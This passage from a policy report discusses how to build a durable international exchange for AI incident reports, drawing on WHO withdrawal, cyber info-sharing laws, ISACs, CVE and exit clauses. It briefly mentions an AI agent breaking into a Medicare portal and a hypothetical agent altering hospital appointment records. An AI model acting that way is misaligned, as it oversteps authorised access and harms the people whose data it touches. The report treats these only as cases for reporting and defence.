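Unlike the other three forms, a domestic statute can make companies report on its own. It can also protect officials who want to share, particularly if it requires them to pass certain reports to foreign partners rather than just permitting it. But a government can stall a law without repealing it. In 2022 Congress ordered a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The rule missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times'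 *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Designers can combine legal forms. Agencies could start exchanging warnings under a memorandum within months, while governments negotiate a short treaty that covers only the duties to report, answer questions and keep secrets. Each member would also need a statute that requires its companies to supply the information.

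### The American withdrawal from the WHO

The WHO is a good test of the treaty form because the United States has tried to leave it twice in recent years. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the country's right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues in full for the current financial year.

President Trump first gave notice that the US would leave the World Health Organization in July 2020. The withdrawal would have taken effect in July 2021, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office, 20 January 2025. The UN received the formal letter that week (Ahmad, 2025, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision*), and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026.

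The notice period was the same both times, but only the first ran past an election. If a government with a four-year term gives notice at a random moment, there is a 25 per cent chance (12/48) that its term will end before a 12-month notice period does. The chance is about 8 per cent with four months' notice and 50 per cent with two years' notice. The real chance of a change of government during the notice period is probably lower, because a government that campaigned on leaving tends to act early in its term and may win re-election.

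The second notice year did little to keep cooperation going. Within a week of the president's order, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its staff to stop working with the WHO immediately. The United States left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and officials denied that it had to pay before leaving. The WHO had no way to collect the money. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out around 1950, and later came back and paid part of the dues they had missed, but that depended on their wanting to return.

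The United States also rejected new reporting rules on 18 July 2025. The WHO's members had adopted the rules in June 2024 as amendments to the International Health Regulations, and they would bind every member that did not reject them by 19 July 2025. An opt-out rule like this helps with governments that are slow or distracted, since doing nothing means accepting the change. But it can't bind a government that objects, and it leaves countries following different versions of the same regulations. The regulations are also unclear on whether a member that leaves the WHO is still bound by the old version.

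Some technical exchange continued. American scientists joined the WHO's meeting on flu vaccines online in February 2025. In November 2025, ten months into the notice year, the American focal point notified the WHO of the first known human case of H5N5 bird flu. By the time the exit took effect, the administration said it had ended official participation in the WHO's committees and technical working groups. California joined the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network the day after the exit took effect. That network brings together health agencies and research bodies, so a US state could join without a treaty.

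Other routes have come under pressure. The Pan American Health Organization has its own constitution and serves as the WHO's regional office, but *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) describes a US government proposal to end its funding. *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States released $600 million for the vaccine alliance Gavi but cut the WHO off from that money. A dispute with one organisation can therefore spread to others that work with it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much information American scientists and the WHO still share informally.

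The WHO continued with its other members, but it cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*.

The H5N5 notice is the most encouraging part of this record. The duty to report was narrow, a permanent office carried it out, and the regulations gave officials no discretion over whether to report a new type of influenza. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that an AI exchange should have a short list of events that a duty officer reports without asking a minister.

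### Exit terms a designer can choose

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for a different kind of agreement, one that would limit the training of frontier AI models. He puts this at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of those agreements require longer notice. The 86 are probably the agreements with exit clauses from a larger random sample, because Helfer reports that the same study found such clauses in 60 per cent of 142 treaties. Most of the 142 were between two countries, so they are an imperfect guide for a group of ten or more.

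The table gives some individual examples, mostly from Finke's survey of comparable treaties.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The state must explain which extraordinary events made it leave |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | As above |
| START, the US-Soviet arms treaty of 1991 | 6 months | As above |
| Convention on nuclear accidents | 12 months | None |
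| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | No exit for about 14 years; one state's notice ended the treaty for all |

**Notice period.** Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long, and his signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. If the United States left an incident exchange, the other members would need to arrange direct reports from American developers, perhaps by changing their own laws, and few parliaments could do that in four months. Twelve months is a better choice. It is also the Vienna Convention's default where a treaty allows exit without setting a period, so foreign ministry lawyers already know it.

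The Paris Agreement's longer lock-in preserved US membership better than US cooperation. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the rules prevented it from doing so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. In the meantime, his government largely stopped trying to meet the country's commitments. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021.

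**Duties during notice.** Normally, all members' duties continue until a withdrawal takes effect. In an information exchange, this would oblige the other members to keep sending sensitive findings for a year to a government that has announced its departure. They should instead be allowed to stop sending it test methods and other long-lived material on the day it gives notice. The departing state should still report incidents, answer questions and receive warnings. If it lost everything at once, it would have a good reason to give no notice and simply stop reporting. What to do about a member that stays but can't be trusted is a separate decision.

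**Return and deletion of data.** The departing state should delete restricted material and certify the deletion within about 30 days of giving notice. This deadline should fall before the exit takes effect, while the other states still have warnings to offer and therefore some influence over whether it complies. Returning files means little because anyone can copy them, but the departing state can hand back equipment and registered documents.

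Access to shared databases is easier to end. Under its withdrawal agreement with the EU, Britain lost access to EU databases when the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and British police stopped receiving live European alerts on wanted people and stolen goods. This did not require British officials to delete anything. It hurt both sides, because British police could no longer check those alerts for their European colleagues.

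**Survival clauses.** Some duties should continue after exit, as secrecy does under NATO's agreement. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaties end. An AI agreement could base the period of secrecy on how long each item stays sensitive. A party that leaves also needs to keep consulting the originator before releasing material to a court or parliament, and to complete reports on incidents that began before its exit.

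These survival clauses should also bind the remaining members. If they published a departing government's old reports in revenge, every other member would hesitate to submit its next report. A survival clause gives civil servants under a hostile government a legal reason to refuse an improper order, though it can't force that government to comply. It also obliges a later government to resume complying, without having to negotiate a new deal.

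Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally continues between the remaining parties when one leaves. Negotiators can prevent this by making a particular state essential, as in the test-ban treaty, or by letting one departure end the treaty for everyone, as Japan's 1934 notice did to the Washington Naval Treaty. An exchange should need only three members to exist and name none of them as essential. It should also let a former member rejoin by letter on its old terms, so that a new government can bring its country back within weeks.

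### Whether strict terms keep states away

Governments may refuse to join an agreement they can't easily leave. Helfer describes exit clauses as a kind of insurance for negotiators who don't know how an agreement will turn out. When exit clauses provide that insurance well, more states join and accept deeper commitments. But if leaving is too easy, a government can leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others invest less because they expect it to leave. An economic model by Richardson and Stähler supports this concern, since the possibility of exit in the model lowers the level of cooperation that makes sense at the start.

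Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements to see whether stricter exit rules deter governments from signing. They found the opposite for 2004 to 2014. Compared with agreements that require exactly 12 months' notice, those that require more had about ten times the odds of attracting another signature, and those that require less had about a sixth of the odds. A likely reason is that governments also want protection against others leaving suddenly.

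The result for long notice periods is fragile. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, or roughly a dozen, require more than 12 months' notice, and these may have been popular for other reasons. For 1994 to 2004, the effect was reversed. Environmental agreements also differ from intelligence sharing, where members worry about how partners will use their secrets as well as whether partners will do their share. The study gives little support for a two-year notice period, but it suggests that 12 months would deter few governments.

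Its other results may be more useful to a designer. The odds of a new signature were about one-seventh as high for agreements that allow sanctions for non-compliance as for those that don't. The odds roughly doubled with each step up a four-point scale of flexibility for members that stay, such as the right to opt out of particular provisions. Governments also preferred terms they knew. A government that had signed four agreements with a certain notice period had about twice the odds of signing another with the same period as a government that had signed one.

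An AI exchange could therefore combine an ordinary 12-month notice period for withdrawal with a choice of duties. Every member would accept the short list of urgent reports and the secrecy rules. Each could also opt into sharing near misses, evaluation findings or test methods, and drop any of these at shorter notice without leaving the exchange. A government that had become less willing to share could then openly drop the part it disliked. Under very strict terms, it might instead remain a member but quietly stop sharing.

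### The lapse of the 2015 Act

The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") is a test of how durable a domestic statute can be. It encourages companies to share signs of a cyberattack, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, with the federal government and with each other. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including under antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an exchange between competitors as collusion. The information they give the government is also exempt from public disclosure requests.

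Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it did so at the end of September 2025. Its protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress has since extended them with short-term funding bills. The latest, in September, extends them only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

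Companies could still legally share information during the gaps, but without the Act's protections. The Act continues to protect information they shared before an expiry. During the first gap, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have retroactively protected information shared since the Act expired.

Nobody appears to have measured how much sharing fell. The best public evidence comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members were already committed to sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop, and organisations that never started would not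 appear in anyone's figures. An industry letter in November warned that defenders' speed depends on legal certainty, but the groups that signed it have an interest in making that argument because they want the law renewed.

Daniel did notice fewer alerts from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, over the same year, and blamed cuts in staff and funding. If he is right, ordinary budget decisions reduced the flow of information more visibly than the loss of legal protection did.

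The Act lapsed in a dispute over online speech, which has little to do with sharing threat information. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, has blocked any long-term renewal that doesn't also ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials, which tried to influence content moderation under President Biden. The Act has support in both parties. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate failed to advance its own version in July.

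Because the Act had an expiry date, supporters had to win another vote to keep it in force, and one committee chair could obstruct that. Opponents didn't need the votes to repeal it, and no change of government caused the first lapse. A law that protects companies reporting AI incidents should therefore stay in force until the legislature repeals it.

One argument for expiry dates is that they make legislators revisit old laws. The 2015 Act predates generative AI, and according to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on 20 November 2026 that this makes AI-specific threats difficult to report under the Act. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Legislators can also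 make sure old laws are revisited by requiring a review every few years, with the protections continuing if the review is late.

### A new channel or an existing one

A government that wants AI incident reports can create a channel for them or use one it already has for cyberattacks, financial crime or privacy breaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but still write rules for AI. It lists 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no such provisions of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, fall under EU provisions.

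The EU, Brazil's courts and Japan's government purchasing rules have created new reporting channels, and Kenya and Singapore plan to create them. India, Israel and South Korea mostly use existing ones. South Korea is the oddest case because its general AI law places binding duties on developers but creates no way to report an incident. The only route the survey found is in guidelines for banks and other financial companies, which report to their usual supervisor.

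Existing channels have practical advantages. The regulator has staff, legal powers and a list of the companies it supervises, and those companies already know whom to call. Existing channels are also more likely to survive a change of government. A minister can rename or close an AI institute that few voters have heard of, and the British one has no statutory basis. Closing the office that handles cyberattacks or supervises banks would be much harder. Nearly four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped existed before they took on AI. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those four is still only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

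The main drawback is that an existing channel keeps its original reporting trigger. An AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may trigger no report, however serious. The Medicare breach would probably have triggered a report through a cyber channel, but might not have through a privacy channel. Neither channel would receive a test result showing that an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon.

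Regulators can change what triggers a report under existing rules so that the rules cover AI. India lists attacks carried out with AI among the events that companies must report to its cyber response team within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or generative AI, and its staff can then separate those reports from the rest. Both changes are in guidance, as are seven of the eight existing routes that Schwab and colleagues found. A regulator can issue guidance in weeks, but its next head can withdraw that guidance just as quickly.

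Sharing information through an existing channel also exposes it to political disputes over that channel. If American AI developers had relied on the 2015 Act to share incident reports, they would have lost its protection for six weeks in 2025 because of an argument about social media.

Most members would probably do best to collect reports through existing channels and build only what is missing. None of the rules in the survey creates a body that combines reports from different companies. The exchange could do this if members agreed on a common AI label, a few extra triggers and a short standard form for the reports that their cyber, financial and privacy offices already receive. The label should also mark urgent cases for a duty officer, so that they don't wait in a general inbox as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. If one office stopped passing reports on, the others might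 continue, especially where they answer to different ministers.

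## Choosing who runs and pays for the exchange

Even if national offices collect the reports, someone has to compare them, write the warnings and answer the phone at night. A desk staffed at all hours needs five or six people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,600 of them. Their salaries are a small expense for a government, but a government can stop paying them more easily than it can repeal a law or leave a treaty. Two American organizations that share cybersecurity information learned this in 2025.

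### How an ISAC works

Organisations in the same sector often exchange security information through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and banks, hospitals and electricity companies now have their own. Membership is usually limited to organisations in the sector. Members typically elect a board from among themselves and pay fees that rise with their size. They read alerts, often with Traffic Light Protocol labels, on a private website and discuss more sensitive matters in smaller groups.

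The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, is a division of a non-profit, the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes the ISAC as guided "autonomously" by an executive committee and its members. But CIS limits that autonomy because it controls the ISAC's staffing and has covered its losses.

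Members report more freely if others can't tell who sent a report. If a hospital reports that an AI agent has been changing its appointment records, an analyst at the ISAC removes the hospital's name and anything else that identifies it, such as the names of its computers or the exact number of patients affected. Other members see what the agent did and which internet addresses it used. The analyst keeps a separate record of the sender so members can send the hospital questions through the ISAC.

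This works less well between governments. Thousands of hospitals could have sent that report, but if a ten-member exchange receives a report of a model giving dangerous advice in Swahili, everyone will guess it came from Kenya. The analyst could leave out the language, but Kenya's neighbours would need to know it. A government should therefore assume its partners will recognise its reports. Companies, researchers and users can still be hard to identify, so the record of who sent what is among the most sensitive files the exchange holds. A host that cannot refuse its own government access to that file is a poor choice.

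### The Multi-State ISAC

Federal money kept membership of the Multi-State ISAC free for about 20 years. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) dates the support to 2005. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that the federal government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and ended its remaining support on 30 September, despite a campaign to renew it.

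CIS ended its support for a separate ISAC for election offices in March. It kept the Multi-State ISAC's services going with its own money, spending more than $1 million a month (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*). During that time, federal money still paid for some network sensors, a service that blocks harmful web addresses, and security advisories (Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*). CISA said it would move to supporting state and local governments directly (SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025)). But the administration has also cut CISA heavily, and many local officials are unsure how much help to expect.

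MS-ISAC's members have had to pay since October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 membership had fallen by 70 per cent, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618. Fifteen states, up from 11 in February, were paying for all their local governments, and just over half of the remaining members belonged through one of these states. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost access at once.

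The information itself seems to have declined much less. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) still collected data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both down only slightly. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, said the threat information was as good as before, and its paper *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect "minimal overall". CIS sells the memberships, so it has an interest in saying this. But the governments that dropped out had plausibly contributed little and mostly received information. They have lost the warnings, and some will find it harder to get cyber insurance.

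An AI exchange funded by equal fees would probably lose member countries that have few reports of their own but a great need for warnings. It should therefore send warnings for free and pay for them some other way.

Some federal money may now reach the Multi-State ISAC indirectly. FEMA at first barred states from spending cybersecurity grants on the ISAC's services, but in July 2026 it narrowed the ban to membership fees that bundle several services (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). The Center for Internet Security (CIS) now tells governments that they can use the grants for membership too (*Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the annual funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026). As of December 2026, the ISAC is operating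 with fewer staff and is funded mainly by members' fees, with some subsidies from CIS. Gilligan would not say how long the subsidies will last.

### The CVE catalogue

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Users can match a flaw found by a scanner to the software maker's patch by that number. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under contract to CISA. Software companies and other approved organisations issue most of the numbers.

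On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the CVE programme would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The programme continued without interruption, and the US government went on paying for it. The extension lasted 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million (CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*). Before the extension ended, CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove that end date. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites unnamed sources who say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

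CVE had an international board throughout, but the board could not prevent the crisis. According to Tod Beardsley, a board member writing for runZero (2026), this was because CISA pays for everything, though it holds only three of the 24 seats, and the board lacks the authority to make MITRE improve the data or even update the website. No foreign government has a seat. An amendment proposed in Congress would create a 15-member board with room for foreign officials, let CISA accept foreign money, and keep unspent funds available beyond the end of the year. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The House did not vote on the amendment, and CISA warned against rigid rules, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

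In September 2026 CISA said it would lead CVE "into the foreseeable future". Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, also reports that some experts want another organisation to take over because CISA's budget has been cut. The work is also growing because AI finds flaws faster than people did. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 new entries for the year.

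### European and independent alternatives

The crisis produced two rival plans within a day. Some of CVE's board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over from MITRE. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched GCVE, a system in which organisations issue numbers without a central authority, as The Stack reported. One commentator claims in a post on Energy Central that the Foundation later had more than enough money lined up to run CVE and that CISA campaigned to keep control. The Foundation's ability to run the catalogue remains untested.

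The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took more responsibility inside CVE instead. Since November 2025 it has helped European organisations become issuers of CVE numbers. By August 2026 it supervised 20 organisations, eight of which MITRE had previously supervised, according to *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026). *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that ENISA has now joined CISA and MITRE as the third body at the top of the programme. ENISA also runs a separate European database of flaws. If American funding stopped, Europe would have staff who know the work and issuers used to dealing with them, but somebody would still have to keep MITRE's central systems running.

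Having several catalogues protects users if one is lost, but it makes it harder to tell whether two entries describe the same flaw. Beardsley fears that formal US control of CVE would push other countries to build their own systems and undo 25 years of work on common numbers. With 96,000 entries a year, a 1 per cent error rate in matching two catalogues would cause users to double-count or overlook 960 flaws a year.

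For AI incidents, the errors would also distort the cross-check between governments' and victims' reports. In the earlier example, 12 matches between the two lists gave an estimated total of 100 incidents. If inconsistent numbering caused three of those matches to be missed, the estimate would rise to about 133. An AI exchange would do better to copy ENISA's approach from the start, with one numbering system, several offices that can issue numbers, and a full copy of the public register at each office.

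### Exchanges run by AI companies

AI companies already share some information without a government in charge. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt their training data;
- threats from people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them;
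- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

The published categories don't clearly cover the Medicare breach, since the second concerns attacks on models rather than attacks by them. OpenAI could still have warned the other members that its agent was capable of breaking into a portal. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

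The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. Two months later CISA, which is part of that department, ended its support for the Multi-State ISAC. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways to improve AI security. Better systems for sharing information and incident reports came second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness, which may reflect how hard they are to build.

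The US government has opened its own clearing house for software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said the government had promised too much, though the project could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

A company-run exchange has steadier funding than these government projects, because the running costs are trivial for a frontier developer and no legislature has to approve them each year. The companies also have good reason to keep warning each other about thieves and jailbreaks, because the same attackers threaten all of them.

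It is less dependable for incidents that embarrass a member. A company can leave out a report that would help a competitor or a plaintiff, and outsiders would not know. Money can also create awkward ties. CIS has begun a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot could be very useful to towns with hardly any security staff, but an ISAC that had to warn its members about an OpenAI agent would be warning them about its own partner. There is no sign so far that this has affected a warning.

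A company-run exchange would also be exposed to political pressure. The Forum's best-known members are all American or American-owned, so a White House request like the one about British testers could stop reports from every major contributor at the same time. The Forum is useful as one source of reports, but an international exchange should not depend on it for money or let it decide what to pass on.

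### How many funders are enough

A small calculation shows what more funders can do for a host. The rates are again invented. Suppose a host has one funder, which drops out at a constant rate of 0.15 a year. The chance that it is still paying after five years is

e^(−0.15 × 5) ≈ 0.47

Now suppose there are three such funders, which drop out independently, and any one of them can carry the whole cost. The host fails only if all three leave, so its chance of lasting five years is

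1 − (1 − 0.47)³ ≈ 0.85

Both conditions matter a great deal. If the host needs at least two of its three funders, its chance of surviving falls to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than with one funder. If it needs all three, the chance is about 11 per cent. Three governments that split a large budget equally may therefore give less security than one government that pays for everything.

The funders may also leave for the same reason. Suppose Canada, Japan and Britain pay for an exchange that has embarrassed several American companies, and the White House threatens all three with tariffs unless they stop. Let c be the yearly rate at which such a shared cause removes all three at once, and keep each funder's total rate at 0.15. The chance of lasting five years becomes

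e^(−5c) × [1 − (1 − e^(−5(0.15 − c)))³]

| Share of each funder's risk that is common to all three | c | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85% |
| Half | 0.075 | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 0.10 | 60% |
| All | 0.15 | 47% |

If two-thirds of the risk is shared, the second and third funders add only 13 percentage points instead of 38. Real governments might not all give in to the same threat, but most of the likely funders are US allies that depend on American trade and AI models. A foundation, or a funder outside the American alliances, would add more protection than another close ally, even if it were somewhat less reliable on its own.

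The core budget should cover the duty desk, the warnings and the register of incidents, and be small enough for any one funder to pay for alone. Training, research and conferences can have separate funding, so that if a funder withdraws, the exchange can cut those activities and keep the duty desk staffed overnight.

A reserve also helps. CIS could keep the Multi-State ISAC going for six months because it had its own money. Suppose a year's reserve gives a host with one funder an even chance of replacing each funder it loses. Its effective failure rate would halve to 0.075, and its chance of lasting five years would rise from 47 to 69 per cent. For a core staff of six, such a reserve might cost about $1 million, which is probably easier to find than two more governments willing to fund the host.

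Members could also charge developers that sell in their markets, much as the WHO's influenza framework charges manufacturers. A charge set by law is safer than a donation, because a company can't threaten to withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Paying the charge should not entitle a company to a seat on the board.

### Four possible hosts

| Host | Main advantage | What a change of government could do | Other weakness |
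|---|---|---|---|
| One national institute | Can start within months, with trained staff and secure systems | Change its mission, cut its staff or demand its files | Other members may see it as one country's project |
| Rotating secretariat | No country keeps control for long | The same, until the next handover | Each handover loses contacts and spreads the files |
| International organisation | Many members pay, and files usually have legal immunity | Withdraw one member's money and staff | Slow to set up, with a membership chosen for other purposes |
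| Non-profit with copies in several jurisdictions | Other offices can continue if one closes | Close or search the office in one country | No immunity, and courts in several countries |

A national institute is the natural first host. Britain already coordinates the Network, and Singapore has helped lead all three joint tests. The United States would be a poor choice whatever its politics. Most reports will come from American companies, so a single decision in Washington could stop both the reports and the office meant to notice that they had stopped.

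Rotating the host among governments is fair, but it exposes the files to more of them. Suppose, as in the shelf-life model, that a government becomes untrustworthy at a rate of 0.10 a year. Over ten years, the chance that a government does so while hosting is about 63 per cent, with or without rotation. Rotation limits the time that members spend under an untrustworthy host. But with two-year terms, five governments will have held the files, including the record of who sent what, by the end of the ten years. It would be better to rotate the chair of the board and leave the staff and files where they are.

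International organisations cope best with the loss of a member. The WHO lost the United States and had to cut its budget by about a fifth, but it still operates. But it is hard to find an organisation with the right members. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, but Kenya and Singapore are not members. The UN includes nearly every country, so members could safely send it only information they would be willing to share with their rivals.

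A non-profit's independence comes from having several funders and working offices in several countries, not from a statement in its founding documents. MITRE and CIS are both non-profits, and one government's decision threatened the work of both. If offices in Canada, Singapore and Switzerland each had a current copy of the warnings and the register, any of them could take over within hours. But each extra copy is another that a court can demand or a thief can steal, so the offices should copy only material that soon goes out of date or isn't very sensitive, and leave sources, test sets and details of unpatched flaws with their originators.

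The record of who sent each report needs more protection. The staff could encrypt it and split the key among three offices, so that any two can open it together but none can open it alone. A government that seized one office could not identify the senders, and if one office were lost, the other two could still open the record. This works only if members replace a lost office before they lose a second.

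The non-profit is probably the best long-term host, because it combines reasonable speed with protection against any single government. Members could let one institute run the exchange for the first two years while they set up the non-profit, provided the institute sends copies to two other countries from the first day. They should put the handover date in the founding agreement, because a host that enjoys the influence may be reluctant to give it up. Unlike CVE's board, the non-profit's board should control the budget and contracts, and no funder should be able to decide alone on matters such as suspending a member.

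## Reducing, suspending and restoring a partner's access

A board that can suspend a member needs rules for when to suspend it, what it still receives while suspended and how it regains access. Intelligence services and associations of security teams have restricted partners many times, mostly without such rules. They usually withheld one kind of material and kept sending the rest.

### Partial cuts to New Zealand and Austria

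New Zealand's Labour government, which came to power in 1984, refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships into its ports. The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so the ban kept out every ship that could carry them. Herbert reports in *N.Z. has ‘withdrawn’ co-operation* that, according to the American ambassador, the United States first spent seven months trying to persuade New Zealand to change its policy.

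In February 1985 the United States ended joint exercises with New Zealand, reduced the raw military intelligence it sent and began to phase out training for New Zealand officers. But it promised to keep sending all intelligence important to New Zealand's security, Prime Minister David Lange said in the Los Angeles Times' *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties*. President Reagan had decided that New Zealand should lose the privileges of a close ally but face no economic retaliation, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*. The loss still hurt, and New Zealand's military chiefs took their concerns to parliament in October 1986, the Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand military says defense rift with US hurts* reports.

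By then the United States had also suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie* reported that the suspension would last unless New Zealand changed its policy. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it. The suspension ended anyway in the late 2000s, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. It is less clear when intelligence sharing fully resumed. The American condition concerned ships, not how New Zealand protected secrets, so better security could not have met it.

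Austria's partners worried about the safety of the secrets they had shared. In February 2018 police raided Austria's domestic intelligence service (the BVT) and the home of the head of its extremism department. The BVT was part of the interior ministry, which was run by Herbert Kickl of the far-right Freedom Party. The raid may have exposed data from Germany, according to *Secret document* (2019), an article about a leaked security review of the BVT.

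Each foreign service decided for itself how to respond, and the public evidence is uneven. Electrospaces, a blog about intelligence services, describes a leaked document showing that Finland's service did not want to share counter-intelligence information with the BVT. An Austrian member of parliament claimed that Britain and the Netherlands had restricted their sharing, according to Euronews (2019). The BVT also stopped attending working groups of the Club de Berne, an informal network of European services. Euronews attributes this to the leak of a club memo to an Austrian newspaper, and Electrospaces to the wider distrust.

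The Club de Berne then reviewed the BVT's security. It identified political infiltration by an insider as one of the main dangers and recommended asking staff during vetting whether they belonged to extremist organisations. Austria replaced the BVT with a new service in December 2021. Outsiders can't tell how much access Austria's partners have restored, but the review gave Austria a list of faults to fix, which New Zealand never had. The review leaked, so an exchange should keep such reports as secure as the material they concern.

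### Suspensions after the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, associations reacted at very different speeds. TF-CSIRT, a European network of incident response teams, suspended the Russian team RU-CERT after four days, and the suspension was still in place in August 2026.

FIRST, the association behind the Traffic Light Protocol, suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in March 2022. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) confirms that a letter to the company called its suspension temporary. Kaspersky complained that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine names eight Russian teams and says FIRST treated Belarus the same way, but it is a partisan outlet that accuses FIRST of being a cover for espionage, so its list may be unreliable. FIRST's public standards,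 including the Traffic Light Protocol, stayed open to everyone. It is unclear whether any of the teams have regained their membership.

Incident response teams also help each other stop attacks that pass through hijacked computers. If criminals attack a Polish hospital through a Russian university's server, the Polish team needs someone in Russia to respond. Suspending contact with the Russian team makes sense if it passes what it learns to attackers, but doing so also makes the hospital harder to protect.

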